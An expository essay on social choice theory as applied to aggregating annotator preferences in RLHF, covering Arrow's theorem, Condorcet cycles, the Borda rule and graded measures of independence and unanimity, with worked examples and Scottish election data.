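# Graded social-choice axioms: which fairness properties can an aggregate of human preferences satisfy together?

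## What is being aggregated, and what did Arrow prove about it?

Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of several people into one collective preference. The people may be voters, committee members or, in recent work on artificial intelligence, the annotators whose judgements are used to train a language model. The subject goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the 1780s studied how particular voting methods behaved. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, started instead from the properties that a reasonable method ought to have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and a 1951 book, he listed these properties, which theorists call axioms, and asked which methods have them. He found that a short list of mild-looking axioms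 excludes every method except rule by one person.

In classical social choice theory, a method either satisfies an axiom or fails it, and a single counterexample is enough to show that it fails. A graded axiom instead assigns a number for how far the method satisfies the property, so we can ask how high a method can score on several axioms at once. To answer that, we first need the original axioms and some idea of what is being aggregated when a model is trained on human judgements.

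### From comparisons to a training signal

Most developers of large language models collect preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. A pretrained model generates responses to a set of prompts. Annotators pick the response they prefer from two responses to the same prompt, often by a stated criterion such as helpfulness. The developer then fits a reward model, typically a neural network that assigns each response a number, so that the numbers make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its responses earn high rewards. The adjusted model is called the policy.

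Some developers instead ask annotators to rank or score several responses at once. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In constitutional AI, a second language model makes the comparisons using a list of written principles, so the principles roughly take the place of the annotators.

The link between choices and rewards is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that an annotator picks A is

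P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the gap between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%; a gap of about 0.85 gives 70%.

The procedure assumes that one true reward function lies behind everybody's choices and that departures from it are noise. If the annotators instead have different preferences, the fit still returns one number per response, so it settles their disagreement by an implicit voting rule, even if the developer has never thought about voting rules. Conitzer and colleagues call this "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

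### Profiles, rules and outputs

Alternatives are the things being compared, which in training are candidate responses to a prompt. A profile consists of every annotator's ranking of the alternatives. Three alternatives allow six strict rankings, so ten annotators can produce 6^10, or 60,466,176, profiles. (Arrow also allowed ties, which raises the number of possible rankings from six to thirteen.) An aggregation rule is a function that assigns an output to each profile. It must cover every possible profile because the developer chooses the rule before knowing what the annotators will prefer.

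The output of aggregation can be a ranking, a single winner, a reward function or a lottery. Arrow worked with a collective ranking. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, separates rules that return a ranking (social welfare functions) from rules that return only a winner (social choice functions). A reward function ranks responses and also specifies how far apart they are. A lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives. Lotteries suit language models fairly well, because a model that samples its responses already defines a probability distribution over them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may even count against giving a single fixed answer to a controversial question, because any one answer will leave out considerations that matter to one side.

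### Ten annotators, three responses

Suppose ten annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, as follows.

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The simplest way to combine these rankings is to take a majority vote on each pair. Seven of the ten annotators prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in pairwise votes. This profile has none, because each response loses to one of the others.

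No reward function can reproduce those percentages. To match 70% for A over B, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of 0.85 between them, and it needs the same gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is then about 1.69, which implies that 84% of annotators should choose A over C, but only 40% do. The fitted rewards must therefore get at least one of the three majorities wrong.

The Borda rule avoids cycles by scoring positions. Each annotator gives a response one point for every response they rank below it, so with three responses the points are 2, 1 and 0. Here A gets 11 points, B gets 10 and C gets 9. The Borda ranking is therefore A, B, C, even though six annotators prefer C to A.

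The Borda rule can also pass over a Condorcet winner when one exists, so its result cannot always be excused on the ground that a cycle forces somebody to lose. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives a stylised American presidential election with 100,000 voters, in which Gore beats Bush by 51,000 to 49,000 and also beats the other two candidates. But Bush wins on Borda points, 246,000 to 200,000, because nearly half the voters put Gore third while almost nobody puts Bush below second.

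### The conditions and the theorem

Arrow's conditions have settled into a standard form since he restated them in 1963. Applied to annotators, they are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns an output for every possible profile.
- Transitivity: the output is a ranking, possibly with ties. If it places x above y and y above z, it places x above z.
- Unanimity, also known as the Pareto condition: if every annotator prefers x to y, the aggregate ranks x above y.
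- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if each annotator orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the aggregate orders x and y the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no annotator whose strict preferences the aggregate follows on every pair in every profile.

Independence compares two profiles over the same alternatives, but people often mistake it for a condition about adding or removing candidates. Arrow added to the confusion by illustrating it with a candidate who dies after the poll, a case in which nobody's preferences change. The Borda rule violates independence. Suppose the four annotators who ranked A, B, C now rank B, A, C. Four annotators still prefer A to C, and six still prefer C to A. Yet the points are now 7 for A, 14 for B and 9 for C, which puts C above A, when A was above C before the change.

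Scholars disagree about whether that is a fault. The political theorist Gerry Mackie points out that the alternatives Arrow called irrelevant can be relevant in any ordinary sense. In the American election of 2000, for example, preferences about Ralph Nader were real information about voters choosing between Bush and Gore. Iain McLean defends independence by arguing that rules without it encourage people to misreport their rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little anyone has written to justify the condition, considering how much depends on it.

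Arrow proved that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of annotators. In this setting, any rule that accepts every profile, always returns a transitive ranking, and satisfies unanimity and independence therefore has a dictator.

Arrow's theorem requires at least three alternatives. With two, majority voting meets every condition. Grossi states Kenneth May's 1952 theorem for an odd number of voters, where simple majority is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike, never returns a tie and never drops a winner for gaining support. A developer can therefore use majority voting to compare two responses, but problems arise when many such comparisons have to be combined into a single order.

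### Why one person ends up deciding

Arrow's theorem has many proofs. Arrow's own showed that a "decisive" voter must exist, and Salvador Barberà later used only the weaker idea of a "pivotal" voter, according to *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument* (2019). One of the shortest proofs tracks groups of people, and Miku (2022) takes it from Amartya Sen in *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma*. A close variant can be applied to the ten annotators.

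The proof starts with a rule that meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship. A group is decisive if the aggregate follows it on every pair where its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. By unanimity, all ten annotators together are decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group.

In the example, seven annotators prefer A to B, four with the ranking A, B, C and three with C, A, B. If these seven are decisive, the aggregate must place A above B. Where does it place C?

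If the aggregate ranks A above C, it matches the preference of only the four, since the other six prefer C to A. If it instead ranks C level with A or higher, then transitivity puts C above B, since A is above B. That matches the preference of only the three, since the other seven prefer B to C. Either way, a smaller group has determined the ranking of a pair against everyone else's preference. By independence, it will do so for that pair in every profile where the annotators split the same way on it.

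A group that can win one pair against full opposition can win every pair. Suppose the group gets x ranked over y when everyone else prefers y, and let z be any third alternative. Consider a profile in which the group ranks x, y, z, and everyone else puts y on top and orders x and z however they like. The aggregate ranks x above y by assumption and y above z by unanimity, so it ranks x above z by transitivity. Since the outsiders could order x and z either way, independence implies that the group always gets x over z, with or without opposition. A similar profile with z at the top of the group's ranking gives it z over y, and repeating these steps covers every pair, so the smaller group is decisive.

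The rest of the proof repeats this step. We split the new group in two and assign one of the three rankings in the Condorcet cycle to each part and the third to everyone outside the group. One of the two parts is then also decisive. Each round removes at least one person, so after at most nine rounds one annotator remains, and that annotator is a dictator.

The proof uses Condorcet's cycle at each round, so one can regard the theorem as an enlargement of his paradox. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) takes that view in its title, and its lemmas rely on the same device, since if one of them were false, some profile of three alternatives would aggregate to a cycle. The proof also shows how familiar rules avoid the theorem's conclusion. Under the Borda rule, a group that prevails on A and C in one profile can lose on the same pair in another profile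 with the same split, so its privilege never spreads. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but not transitivity. On the running profile, it places A above B, B above C and C above A.

### How annotation differs from an election

All of this assumes that ten people have each ranked every option, which is rarely the case in annotation projects. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare the two settings and find that they differ in what people choose between, what people report and what the process has to produce.

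An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, but a language model's possible responses are practically endless. Dai and Fleisig treat each pairing of a prompt with a response as its own alternative, since the reward model must eventually score any of them. In the standard theory, each voter ranks all the candidates, but an annotator compares only a few pairs, often from hand-picked prompts. Only a few annotators see each response, and there is no guarantee which ones. The annotators may also not represent the wider population.

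The choice of which annotators see which comparisons can hide a disagreement completely. Suppose each of the ten annotators answers only one question. The four who rank A, B, C compare A with C, and all choose A. The three who rank B, C, A compare B with C and choose B. The three who rank C, A, B compare A with B and choose A. The ten judgements are consistent with each other and give the developer the ranking A, B, C. But six of the ten annotators prefer C to A, and no aggregation rule can take that majority into account because none of the six was asked to compare the two.

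The output of an election is a winner or perhaps a short list, while a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, as if an election also had to rate next year's candidates. Dai and Fleisig therefore divide the learning problem into generalising from known preferences to new responses and deciding how to combine conflicting preferences. They argue that RLHF research has focused almost exclusively on generalisation, which makes sense only if annotators have no important disagreements.

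They also rewrite some of the axioms to fit. In their model, a list of numbers describes each response, and each annotator has a list of weights that turns those numbers into a personal reward. Unanimity then becomes a condition on scores. If every annotator in the population, including those the developer never consulted, values one response above another by more than some margin ε, the reward model must score it higher by more than ε. Their version of Condorcet consistency differs more from the original. It depends on whether the average annotator's reward for one response exceeds that for another by the margin, not on how many annotators prefer it. If the six annotators who prefer C to A do so by one unit each, and the other four prefer A by two units each, the average reward is 0.2 higher for A even though the majority prefers C. That seems to me closer to a sum of utilities than to Condorcet's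 own criterion.

Arrow's theorem still applies to training, even though its framework assumes a fixed slate and full rankings. If no good rule exists for one fixed set of people and alternatives, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasons, there is presumably none that will serve over and over as both change. Suppose, generously, that every annotator compares every pair of responses. A reward function orders responses transitively, because numbers do. A fit to pooled comparisons treats the annotators as interchangeable, so none of them can be a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, the resulting order must then violate unanimity or independence on some profile. (Some researchers interpret Bradley–Terry fitting as a form of Borda count, which would point to independence.)

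### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Four simple rules illustrate the verdicts. The fixed-ranking rule in the table returns A, B, C whatever the annotators think.

| Rule | Unanimity | Independence | Transitivity | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Borda | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Fixed ranking | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| One annotator's ranking | pass | pass | pass | fail |

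Each of the four rules fails exactly one condition, though hardly anyone would regard them as equally good. By this test, a developer who ignored the annotators altogether would do as well as one who used the Borda rule.

The verdicts also don't distinguish among the rules that people take seriously. The usual lesson from the decades of work after Arrow, which Conitzer and colleagues also draw, is that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes requires weakening independence. That still leaves many rules. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters on which the Borda rule returns the ranking C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, returns A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in a cycle, returns B, C, A. These well-known rules each put a different alternative first, but all three fail independence.

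Arrow's theorem does not show that asking the public is hopeless. Dai and Fleisig warn against reading it that way, because which axioms are worth having depends on the decision at hand. But a developer who follows their advice and gives up a little independence or transitivity needs to know how much they are giving up, and the theorem provides no way to measure that.

*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2018) shows how little Arrow's theorem alone implies about how often a rule fails. Suppose each of n annotators picks one of the six rankings of three alternatives at random. If a rule satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator, Arrow's theorem implies that at least one profile gives a non-transitive result, so the probability of such a result is at least 6^-n. For ten annotators, that is one in 60,466,176. A rule that fails this rarely still violates transitivity, as does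 a rule that fails on half of all profiles.

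## What does it mean to satisfy an axiom to a degree?

One way to grade a rule is to count the profiles on which it violates the axiom, but this ignores how severe each violation is. Suppose one rule overrules nine out of ten annotators on one profile in a million, and another overrules six out of ten on half of all profiles. The first rule fails less often but more severely, so which rule comes closer to satisfying the axiom depends on the scale we choose.

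Bardier (2025), in *The probability of satisfying axioms*, sorts the existing measures into those that record the intensity of a violation and those that record how plausible it is. Strategyproofness, the condition that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, has measures of both kinds. We can measure how much a voter could gain by lying, or count the profiles on which some voter has a reason to lie. Work on aggregation uses at least five scales, and a result on one often can't be converted to another.

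### Five scales

A quota is the share of annotators who must agree on how to order a pair before the aggregate has to order it the same way. Ordinary unanimity is a quota of 100%. A rule that also follows every majority of at least 70% satisfies a stronger condition, so a rule can be graded by the lowest quota it meets on every profile. In the running example, a quota of 70% requires A above B and B above C. Lowering the quota to 60% also requires C above A, and no ranking can satisfy all three requirements.

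Independence is graded differently, by the information a rule may use. Arrow's condition is at the strict end, because a rule ranking two options may use only the annotators' orderings of those two. Maskin (2022), in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, objects that this makes a voting rule insensitive to how strongly people hold their preferences, and he proposes a modified condition. Relaxations like his are usually separate conditions, some stricter than others, without a numerical measure of strictness.

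Simulation studies commonly report the share of profiles on which a rule violates an axiom. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) gives these violation rates for rules that elect several winners. With five alternatives, the Borda rule's average rate across the tested axioms was 1.2%, but its rate was 0.2% for the Pareto condition and 9.6% for the condition about Condorcet winners.

These rates depend on which profiles the tester draws and, if the axiom compares two profiles, on how the tester makes one from the other. Monotonicity, for example, requires that an alternative never rank lower because it gained support. To test it, *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) has a random share of the voters (between 20% and 80%) move the first-place alternative up their rankings, and counts a violation if its position in the result changes. Having a single voter move it up could give quite a different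 rate. Mossel's theorem also uses random profiles. It describes a trade-off, for rules that satisfy independence, between being close to transitive and being far from a dictatorship.

We can also measure how badly a rule fails an axiom on a single profile. In the running example, a rule that ranks A above C overrules six annotators, while one that ranks B above A overrules seven.

Finally, if the output is a lottery, an axiom can hold with a certain probability. Suppose a developer picks one of the ten annotators at random and adopts that person's ranking. A then ranks above B with probability 70%, and C ranks above A with probability 60%. The probability that one response ranks above another equals the share of annotators who prefer it, so a unanimous preference is always respected.

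Bardier objects to measures of intensity mainly because each applies to only one axiom. If we know how far a rule departs from unanimity and how far it departs from independence, we still don't know how well it satisfies the two together. Probabilities can be combined, he argues, because they all measure the same thing. In his illustration, a rule satisfies one axiom with probability 0.8, another with probability 0.4, and both at once with probability 0.35, slightly more than the 0.32 we would expect if the two were unrelated. The drawbacks are that somebody has to specify how likely each profile is, and that a narrow failure counts as much as a gross one.

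He also borrows a distinction from the economist William Thomson that matters for Arrow's axioms. A punctual axiom restricts the output on each profile separately, whereas a relational axiom restricts how outputs on different profiles relate to each other. Unanimity is punctual, since we can look at one profile and see whether the output contradicts a preference everyone shares. Independence is relational, so no single profile can violate it, and grading a rule's independence on one profile requires bringing in other profiles.

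### Maps, frontiers and exchange rates

Once each axiom has a scale, every rule has a grade on each axiom, and we can plot those grades as a point. The map is the set of all combinations of grades that some rule attains. Its frontier consists of the combinations at which no grade can rise unless another falls. Arrow's theorem rules out only one combination, the one in which every axiom is fully satisfied.

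*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) plots the frontier between manipulability and deficit for rules that return lotteries. Manipulability measures how far a rule departs from strategyproofness, and deficit measures how far it falls short on some other goal. The paper characterises the frontier's general structure and computes it for two such goals, with three alternatives and up to 18 people.

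A frontier is useful because it shows how much more fully a developer can satisfy one axiom by relaxing another slightly.

Suppose the developer keeps independence and transitivity but gives up some unanimity. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly studied this trade-off in 1993, and *A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem* (Cato and Sekiguchi, 2010) extended their result. Both rely on a theorem that Robert Wilson proved in 1972. Any transitive rule that satisfies independence on every profile divides the alternatives into blocks, whose order is fixed regardless of the annotators' preferences. Within a block of three or more alternatives, either one annotator dictates (sometimes in reverse, so that the rule reverses their preferences) or all the alternatives tie. A block of two also allows other rules, such as a majority vote.

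We can therefore count what the developer pays. With m alternatives there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, counting (A, B) and (B, A) separately. If no block consists entirely of ties and the blocks have sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, the number of ordered pairs whose ranking is fixed in advance is

Φ = m(m − 1) − [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …].

For six alternatives there are 30 ordered pairs. The table assumes that a different annotator dictates each block.

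| Block sizes | Pairs fixed in advance | Pairs under the most powerful annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 5, 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 22 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 24 | 2 |

The dictator decides ten fewer pairs in the second row than in the top row, but all ten become fixed, so the other annotators gain no influence. Campbell and Kelly's theorem shows that, in general, at least half the pairs are fixed unless one person decides at least half of them. Relaxing unanimity slightly does make the rule a little less dictatorial, but the improvement is rather small for the unanimity given up.

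In the running example with three responses, the developer could always rank C last and choose the order of A and B by majority vote. This rule has no dictator and satisfies independence, but it fixes four of the six ordered pairs regardless of the annotators' rankings, so C stays last even if all ten annotators rank it first.

Other ways of weakening the axioms gain almost nothing. In 1987 Nick Baigent proposed a weaker form of independence. Suppose each annotator's ordering of x and y is the same in two profiles. Arrow's condition requires the same collective order in both, whereas Baigent's forbids only a reversal, so a strict preference in one can become a tie in the other. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) explain in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that any transitive rule over four or more alternatives that satisfies this condition and unanimity still has a vetoer, someone who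 can always stop the aggregate from ranking y above x by preferring x to y.

Holliday and Pacuit show that there can only be one vetoer, so the annotators can't share the veto. Suppose there were two vetoers, and everybody preferred x to y. The first vetoer ranks x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks z, x, y. By unanimity, x comes above y. But the first vetoer prevents z from coming above y, and the second prevents x from coming above z, so x can't come above y, which is a contradiction. The rule must therefore give one annotator a power that nobody else has, so Baigent's concession doesn't help a developer who wants to treat annotators alike.

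Weakening independence sometimes helps. Campbell and Kelly (1997) surveyed such trades in *The Possibility-Impossibility Boundary in Social Choice* and called the prospects dim except when one weakens independence, where even a very small relaxation allows rules that are far from dictatorial. They reached a similar conclusion in *Information and preference aggregation* (2000) for rules that keep transitivity and the Pareto condition. Baigent's condition also relaxes independence, so how much a relaxation gains evidently depends on the scale used to measure it as well as on how far the axiom is weakened.

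### Grading one profile

In 2025 researchers proposed measures of independence (σ_IIA) and unanimity (σ_U), each of which gives a rule a score between 0 and 1 on each profile.

To compute σ_IIA, we remove one alternative from every annotator's ranking, run the rule again, and compare the new result with the old result after striking out the same alternative. The swap distance between the two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently. We divide it by the number of pairs remaining, so that a complete reversal counts as 1, and average over all m alternatives:

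σ_IIA(f, P) = 1 − (1/m) × Σ_C [ d( f(P)^C, f(P^C) ) / ((m − 1)(m − 2)/2) ].

Here f is the rule, P is the profile, and d is the swap distance. The term f(P)^C is the original result with C removed, and f(P^C) is the result when C is absent from the start. A score of 0.9 means that removing an alternative changes the order of the others, on average, by a tenth of a complete reversal.

For σ_U, we take each pair of alternatives and find the share of annotators who agree with the aggregate about it. Let M be the smallest of these shares. Then

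σ_U(f, P) = M / (1 − M) if M is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

So σ_U depends only on the pair where the aggregate has the least support. If 40% of annotators agree with the aggregate on that pair, the score is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If 10% agree, it is 1/9. The score is 0 only when the aggregate contradicts a unanimous preference.

A rule satisfies independence, as measured by σ_IIA, when it scores exactly 1 on every profile, but it satisfies unanimity whenever σ_U is above 0 on every profile. A σ_U of 1 requires the aggregate to respect every majority, which is much stronger than Arrow's unanimity condition and is impossible when the majorities form a cycle. Its inventors describe σ_U as a measure of majoritarianism that extends the unanimity criterion. They extended it because most real elections have no unanimous preference for a rule to violate.

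### Scoring the ten annotators

The Borda rule ranks the three responses in the order A, B, C. If we remove C, A still beats B by seven to three. If we remove A, B still beats C by seven to three. But if we remove B, C beats A by six to four, which reverses their order. One of the three removals therefore reverses the remaining pair, so σ_IIA is 2/3. The pairwise order in the ranking with the least support is A above C, which four annotators prefer, so σ_U is also 2/3.

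Every ranking other than A, B, C does worse on σ_U. Each of the other five contradicts at least one of the two majorities of seven, so M is 0.3 and σ_U is 3/7, or about 0.43.

A general algorithm for finding the ranking with the highest σ_U starts with a graph in which an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each majority vote, weighted by the margin of victory. If the arrows contain no cycle, any ranking that follows them all scores 1. Otherwise, the algorithm repeatedly deletes the arrows with the smallest weight until no cycle remains. In the running example, the arrows from A to B and from B to C each have a margin of four, and the arrow from C to A has a margin of two. Deleting the arrow from C to A leaves the ranking A, B, C.

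The method is greedy, meaning that at each step it makes the choice with the smallest immediate loss without looking ahead, but it still finds an optimal ranking. Among rankings that contradict at least one majority, σ_U depends only on the largest margin the ranking contradicts. If some ranking contradicted only margins smaller than the largest one that the algorithm's ranking contradicts, the algorithm would have removed every arrow against the first ranking by an earlier round and stopped there. With n annotators and m alternatives, the running time is proportional to m²n + m³, so the method is practical for large profiles.

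Maximising σ_IIA one profile at a time is harder, because the score also depends on what the rule would return for each smaller set of responses. Bad rules can also maximise σ_IIA. Removing a response never changes how a dictator ranks the others, so any dictatorship scores 1, as does a rule that ignores the annotators.

| Rule | Result | σ_IIA | σ_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A, B, C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
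| Dictator who ranks A, B, C | A, B, C | 1 | 2/3 |
| Dictator who ranks B, C, A | B, C, A | 1 | 0.43 |
| Dictator who ranks C, A, B | C, A, B | 1 | 0.43 |
| Fixed ranking A, B, C | A, B, C | 1 | 2/3 |

On this profile, a dictator who ranks the responses A, B, C has a higher σ_IIA than the Borda rule, and so does a developer who chose that ranking before asking anyone. Switching to another familiar rule would not help. Under any rule that uses majority voting when only two responses are left, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking of all three agrees with more than two of those results, so the rule's σ_IIA cannot exceed 2/3 here.

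We therefore cannot identify a dictatorship from one profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a related remark by Aanund Hylland that in theories that consider only a single profile, a "dictator" is anyone whose preferences match the outcome, even if everyone had an equal say and that person happened to win every vote. To tell whether someone has power or was lucky, we have to change the profile. If the other nine annotators all come to prefer B to A, a dictator who prefers A still prevails, and σ_U falls to 1/9. If all ten come to prefer B to A, σ_U falls to 0 for the fixed ranking.

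The measures also assume that the rule returns a complete ranking without ties. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, gives A four votes and B and C three each, so B and C tie for second. Ranking B second yields the same scores as Borda, but ranking C second lowers σ_IIA to 1/3 and σ_U to 0.43, although nobody's preferences have changed.

### How much of the frontier does the theorem cover?

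Arrow's theorem can be restated with these two measures: for three or more alternatives, a rule is a dictatorship if and only if σ_IIA = 1 and σ_U > 0 on every profile. The proof translates both conditions back into independence and unanimity, then applies Arrow's result.

As a quantitative result, the theorem is weaker than it looks because it applies only to rules whose σ_IIA is exactly 1 on every profile. If a rule scores 0.99 on even one profile, we cannot use the theorem to determine whether the rule is close to a dictatorship or how high its σ_U can be. The theorem therefore does not describe the frontier between the two measures, which the researchers list as future work.

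For ten annotators and three responses, though, we can work it out by hand. We grade each rule by its lowest score on any profile. Removing one of three responses leaves a single pair, so σ_IIA can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If a rule has σ_IIA = 1 on every profile, the restated theorem implies that it is either a dictatorship or has σ_U = 0 on some profile. A dictator may disagree with all nine other annotators, so the best σ_U that such a rule can guarantee is 1/9.

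A rule that allows σ_IIA to drop to 2/3 can use majority voting when there are two responses, with a fixed way of breaking ties. When there are three, it can follow the pairwise results if they form a ranking, and ignore the narrowest result if they form a cycle. The final ranking then disagrees with at most one pairwise result, so σ_IIA never falls below 2/3. Each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of the three results in a cycle, so the votes for the three results add up to at most 20, and the narrowest has at most six. Ignoring it therefore overrules at most six annotators, which guarantees a σ_U of 2/3. The running profile shows that no rule can guarantee more.

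The frontier in this small case has two points: (σ_IIA, σ_U) = (1, 1/9) and (2/3, 2/3). A developer who accepts the smallest possible reduction in σ_IIA can replace a rule that may overrule nine annotators with one that never overrules more than six. This trade-off is much better than the one Campbell and Kelly found for giving up unanimity. With more responses, σ_IIA takes more finely spaced values and longer cycles become possible, so the argument does not apply without changes.

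The Borda rule falls inside this frontier. It also never overrules more than six of the ten annotators on any pair. An annotator who prefers A to B adds at most two points to A's lead, while one who prefers B takes away at least one, so A needs at least four supporters to finish ahead of B. But Borda's σ_IIA can fall to 1/3. Suppose three annotators rank A, C, B; three rank B, A, C; three rank C, B, A; and one ranks A, B, C. The points are again 11, 10 and 9, and Borda again returns A, B, C. This time six annotators prefer B to A and six prefer C to B, so two of the three removals reverse the result.

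### Two versions of independence

Another problem with treating σ_IIA as a graded form of Arrow's condition is that Arrow's condition keeps the alternatives fixed, whereas σ_IIA compares a profile with one that has fewer alternatives. Holliday and Pacuit distinguish fixed-candidate independence, which applies only when the set of alternatives stays the same, from variable-candidate independence, which also applies when alternatives are added or removed and is therefore more demanding.

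A rule can satisfy Arrow's fixed-set condition without scoring 1 on every profile, which is equivalent to satisfying the variable-candidate condition. Suppose one annotator, who ranks A, B, C, decides whenever there are three responses, and another, who ranks C, A, B, decides whenever there are two. With the set of responses held fixed, the aggregate always follows one person, so the rule satisfies Arrow's condition. On the running profile it returns A, B, C, but removing B puts C above A, and removing A puts C above B, so σ_IIA is 1/3.

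The choice of independence condition also affects what the theorem implies. Holliday and Pacuit prove that, for a given group of people, a rule that satisfies unanimity and fixed-candidate independence has a dictator for each set of three or more alternatives, possibly a different person for each set. Under variable-candidate independence, the same person dictates for every set, including sets of two, where Arrow's own conditions would allow a majority vote.

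One argument for the stronger condition comes from Arrow himself. Besides his well-known example of the dead candidate, he gave one in which two voters rank x, y, z, w and a third ranks z, w, x, y. Borda scoring makes x the winner. If we delete y, which every voter ranks below x, then x ties with z. Arrow thought that deleting y should have made no difference. His objection applies under the variable-candidate version of independence but not the fixed-candidate one, and Holliday and Pacuit suggest that he would have chosen the variable-candidate version if he had formulated his axioms for changing sets of candidates. They also prove that a rule whose results contain no cycles satisfies this version exactly when deleting alternatives before aggregating gives the same result as deleting them afterwards. σ_IIA makes the same comparison, which also applies to training, where a developer might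 discard an unsuitable response either before or after combining the judgements.

Still, Holliday and Pacuit think the condition is too strong. A majority for one candidate over another may be reason enough to rank them in that order when there are only two, but it may not be when a third candidate creates a cycle. In the running example, a majority of six to four is enough to put C above A when those are the only responses. With B present, larger majorities prefer A to B and B to C, which supports putting A above C. If Holliday and Pacuit are right, a σ_IIA of 2/3 on this profile reflects a reasonable response to conflicting evidence, and the dictator gets a perfect score only because it ignores that evidence.

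The measure can also give a score of 1 to a profile involved in a violation of Arrow's condition. In the Borda rule's earlier violation, four annotators switch from A, B, C to B, A, C. On the new profile, Borda returns B, C, A and scores 1 on both measures. Only the lower scores on the original profile reflect the violation.

### Scottish ballots and simulated ones

The researchers who introduced the measures tested five rules on more than 1,000 ranked-ballot elections for Scottish local councils. The rules were Borda, plurality, 2-approval, 3-approval and the single transferable vote (STV). 2-approval and 3-approval give a point to each voter's top two or top three candidates. STV, which Scotland uses for these elections, eliminates weak candidates in rounds and transfers their votes to the remaining candidates. The results for the 2022 election in Renfrewshire's Ward 2, which had five candidates,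 are below.

| | Borda | 3-approval | 2-approval | Plurality | STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of candidates | 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 | 3, 2, 5, 1, 4 | 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 | 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 |
| σ_IIA | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| σ_U | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

All five rules rank candidate 3 first, so they differ only in the lower places. Removing each of the five candidates in turn leaves six pairs each time, which gives 30 comparisons. Borda's 0.93 corresponds to two changes out of 30, and STV's 0.73 to eight. Plurality and STV return the same ranking and so have the same σ_U, but they react differently when a candidate drops out. Their score of 0.44 implies that, on one pair, only about 31% of the voters support the ranking's order. Borda and 2-approval respect every majority in the ward, so its majorities contain no cycle.

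Across all the elections, Borda most often had the highest score on both measures. On σ_U, 3-approval performed much like Borda, plurality performed much like STV, and 2-approval resembled neither pair. Elections with more candidates tended to have a higher σ_IIA and a lower σ_U. The formulas may partly explain this, because an average over removals changes less when each candidate is one of many, while a minimum over pairs tends to fall as the number of pairs grows.

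The comparison is somewhat unfair to STV, which was used in these elections to fill several seats, usually three or four, rather than to rank all the candidates. Scottish voters also often rank only as many candidates as there are seats. The five rules did not include the greedy algorithm, which by construction scores at least as high as Borda on σ_U for every profile. The comparison therefore shows that Borda did best among these five rules, but not that it lies on the frontier.

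The researchers also generated ballots from a Bradley–Terry-type model, with 100 profiles of 1,000 ballots for each setting. In some settings the candidates had similar strengths, and in others one candidate tended to dominate. Borda again did best on both measures. But every ballot in these simulations comes from the same set of candidate strengths, so voters differ only by chance, whereas the ten annotators fall into three camps that want different things.

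## How large a majority can be made binding before the results contradict each other?

When there are more than a few annotators, they seldom agree completely about a pair, so a developer might reasonably make large majorities binding too, by setting a quota q below 100%. The running profile allows a quota of 70% but not one of 60%, because a 60% quota makes the whole cycle binding. Other profiles or longer lists of responses may need a higher quota.

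### The limit for three responses

Each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, as we saw when working out the frontier. The shares of annotators who support each step therefore add up to at most 2. If all three steps reach the quota q, the shares add up to at least 3q, so any quota above 2/3 rules out the cycle.

The shares in the running example, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, add up to 2, which is exactly this limit. Other profiles can spread the same total more evenly. If three equal camps each held one of the example's three rankings, every step of the cycle would get exactly 2/3 support, so a quota of 2/3 would still allow a cycle. For ten annotators, the lowest safe quota is seven votes.

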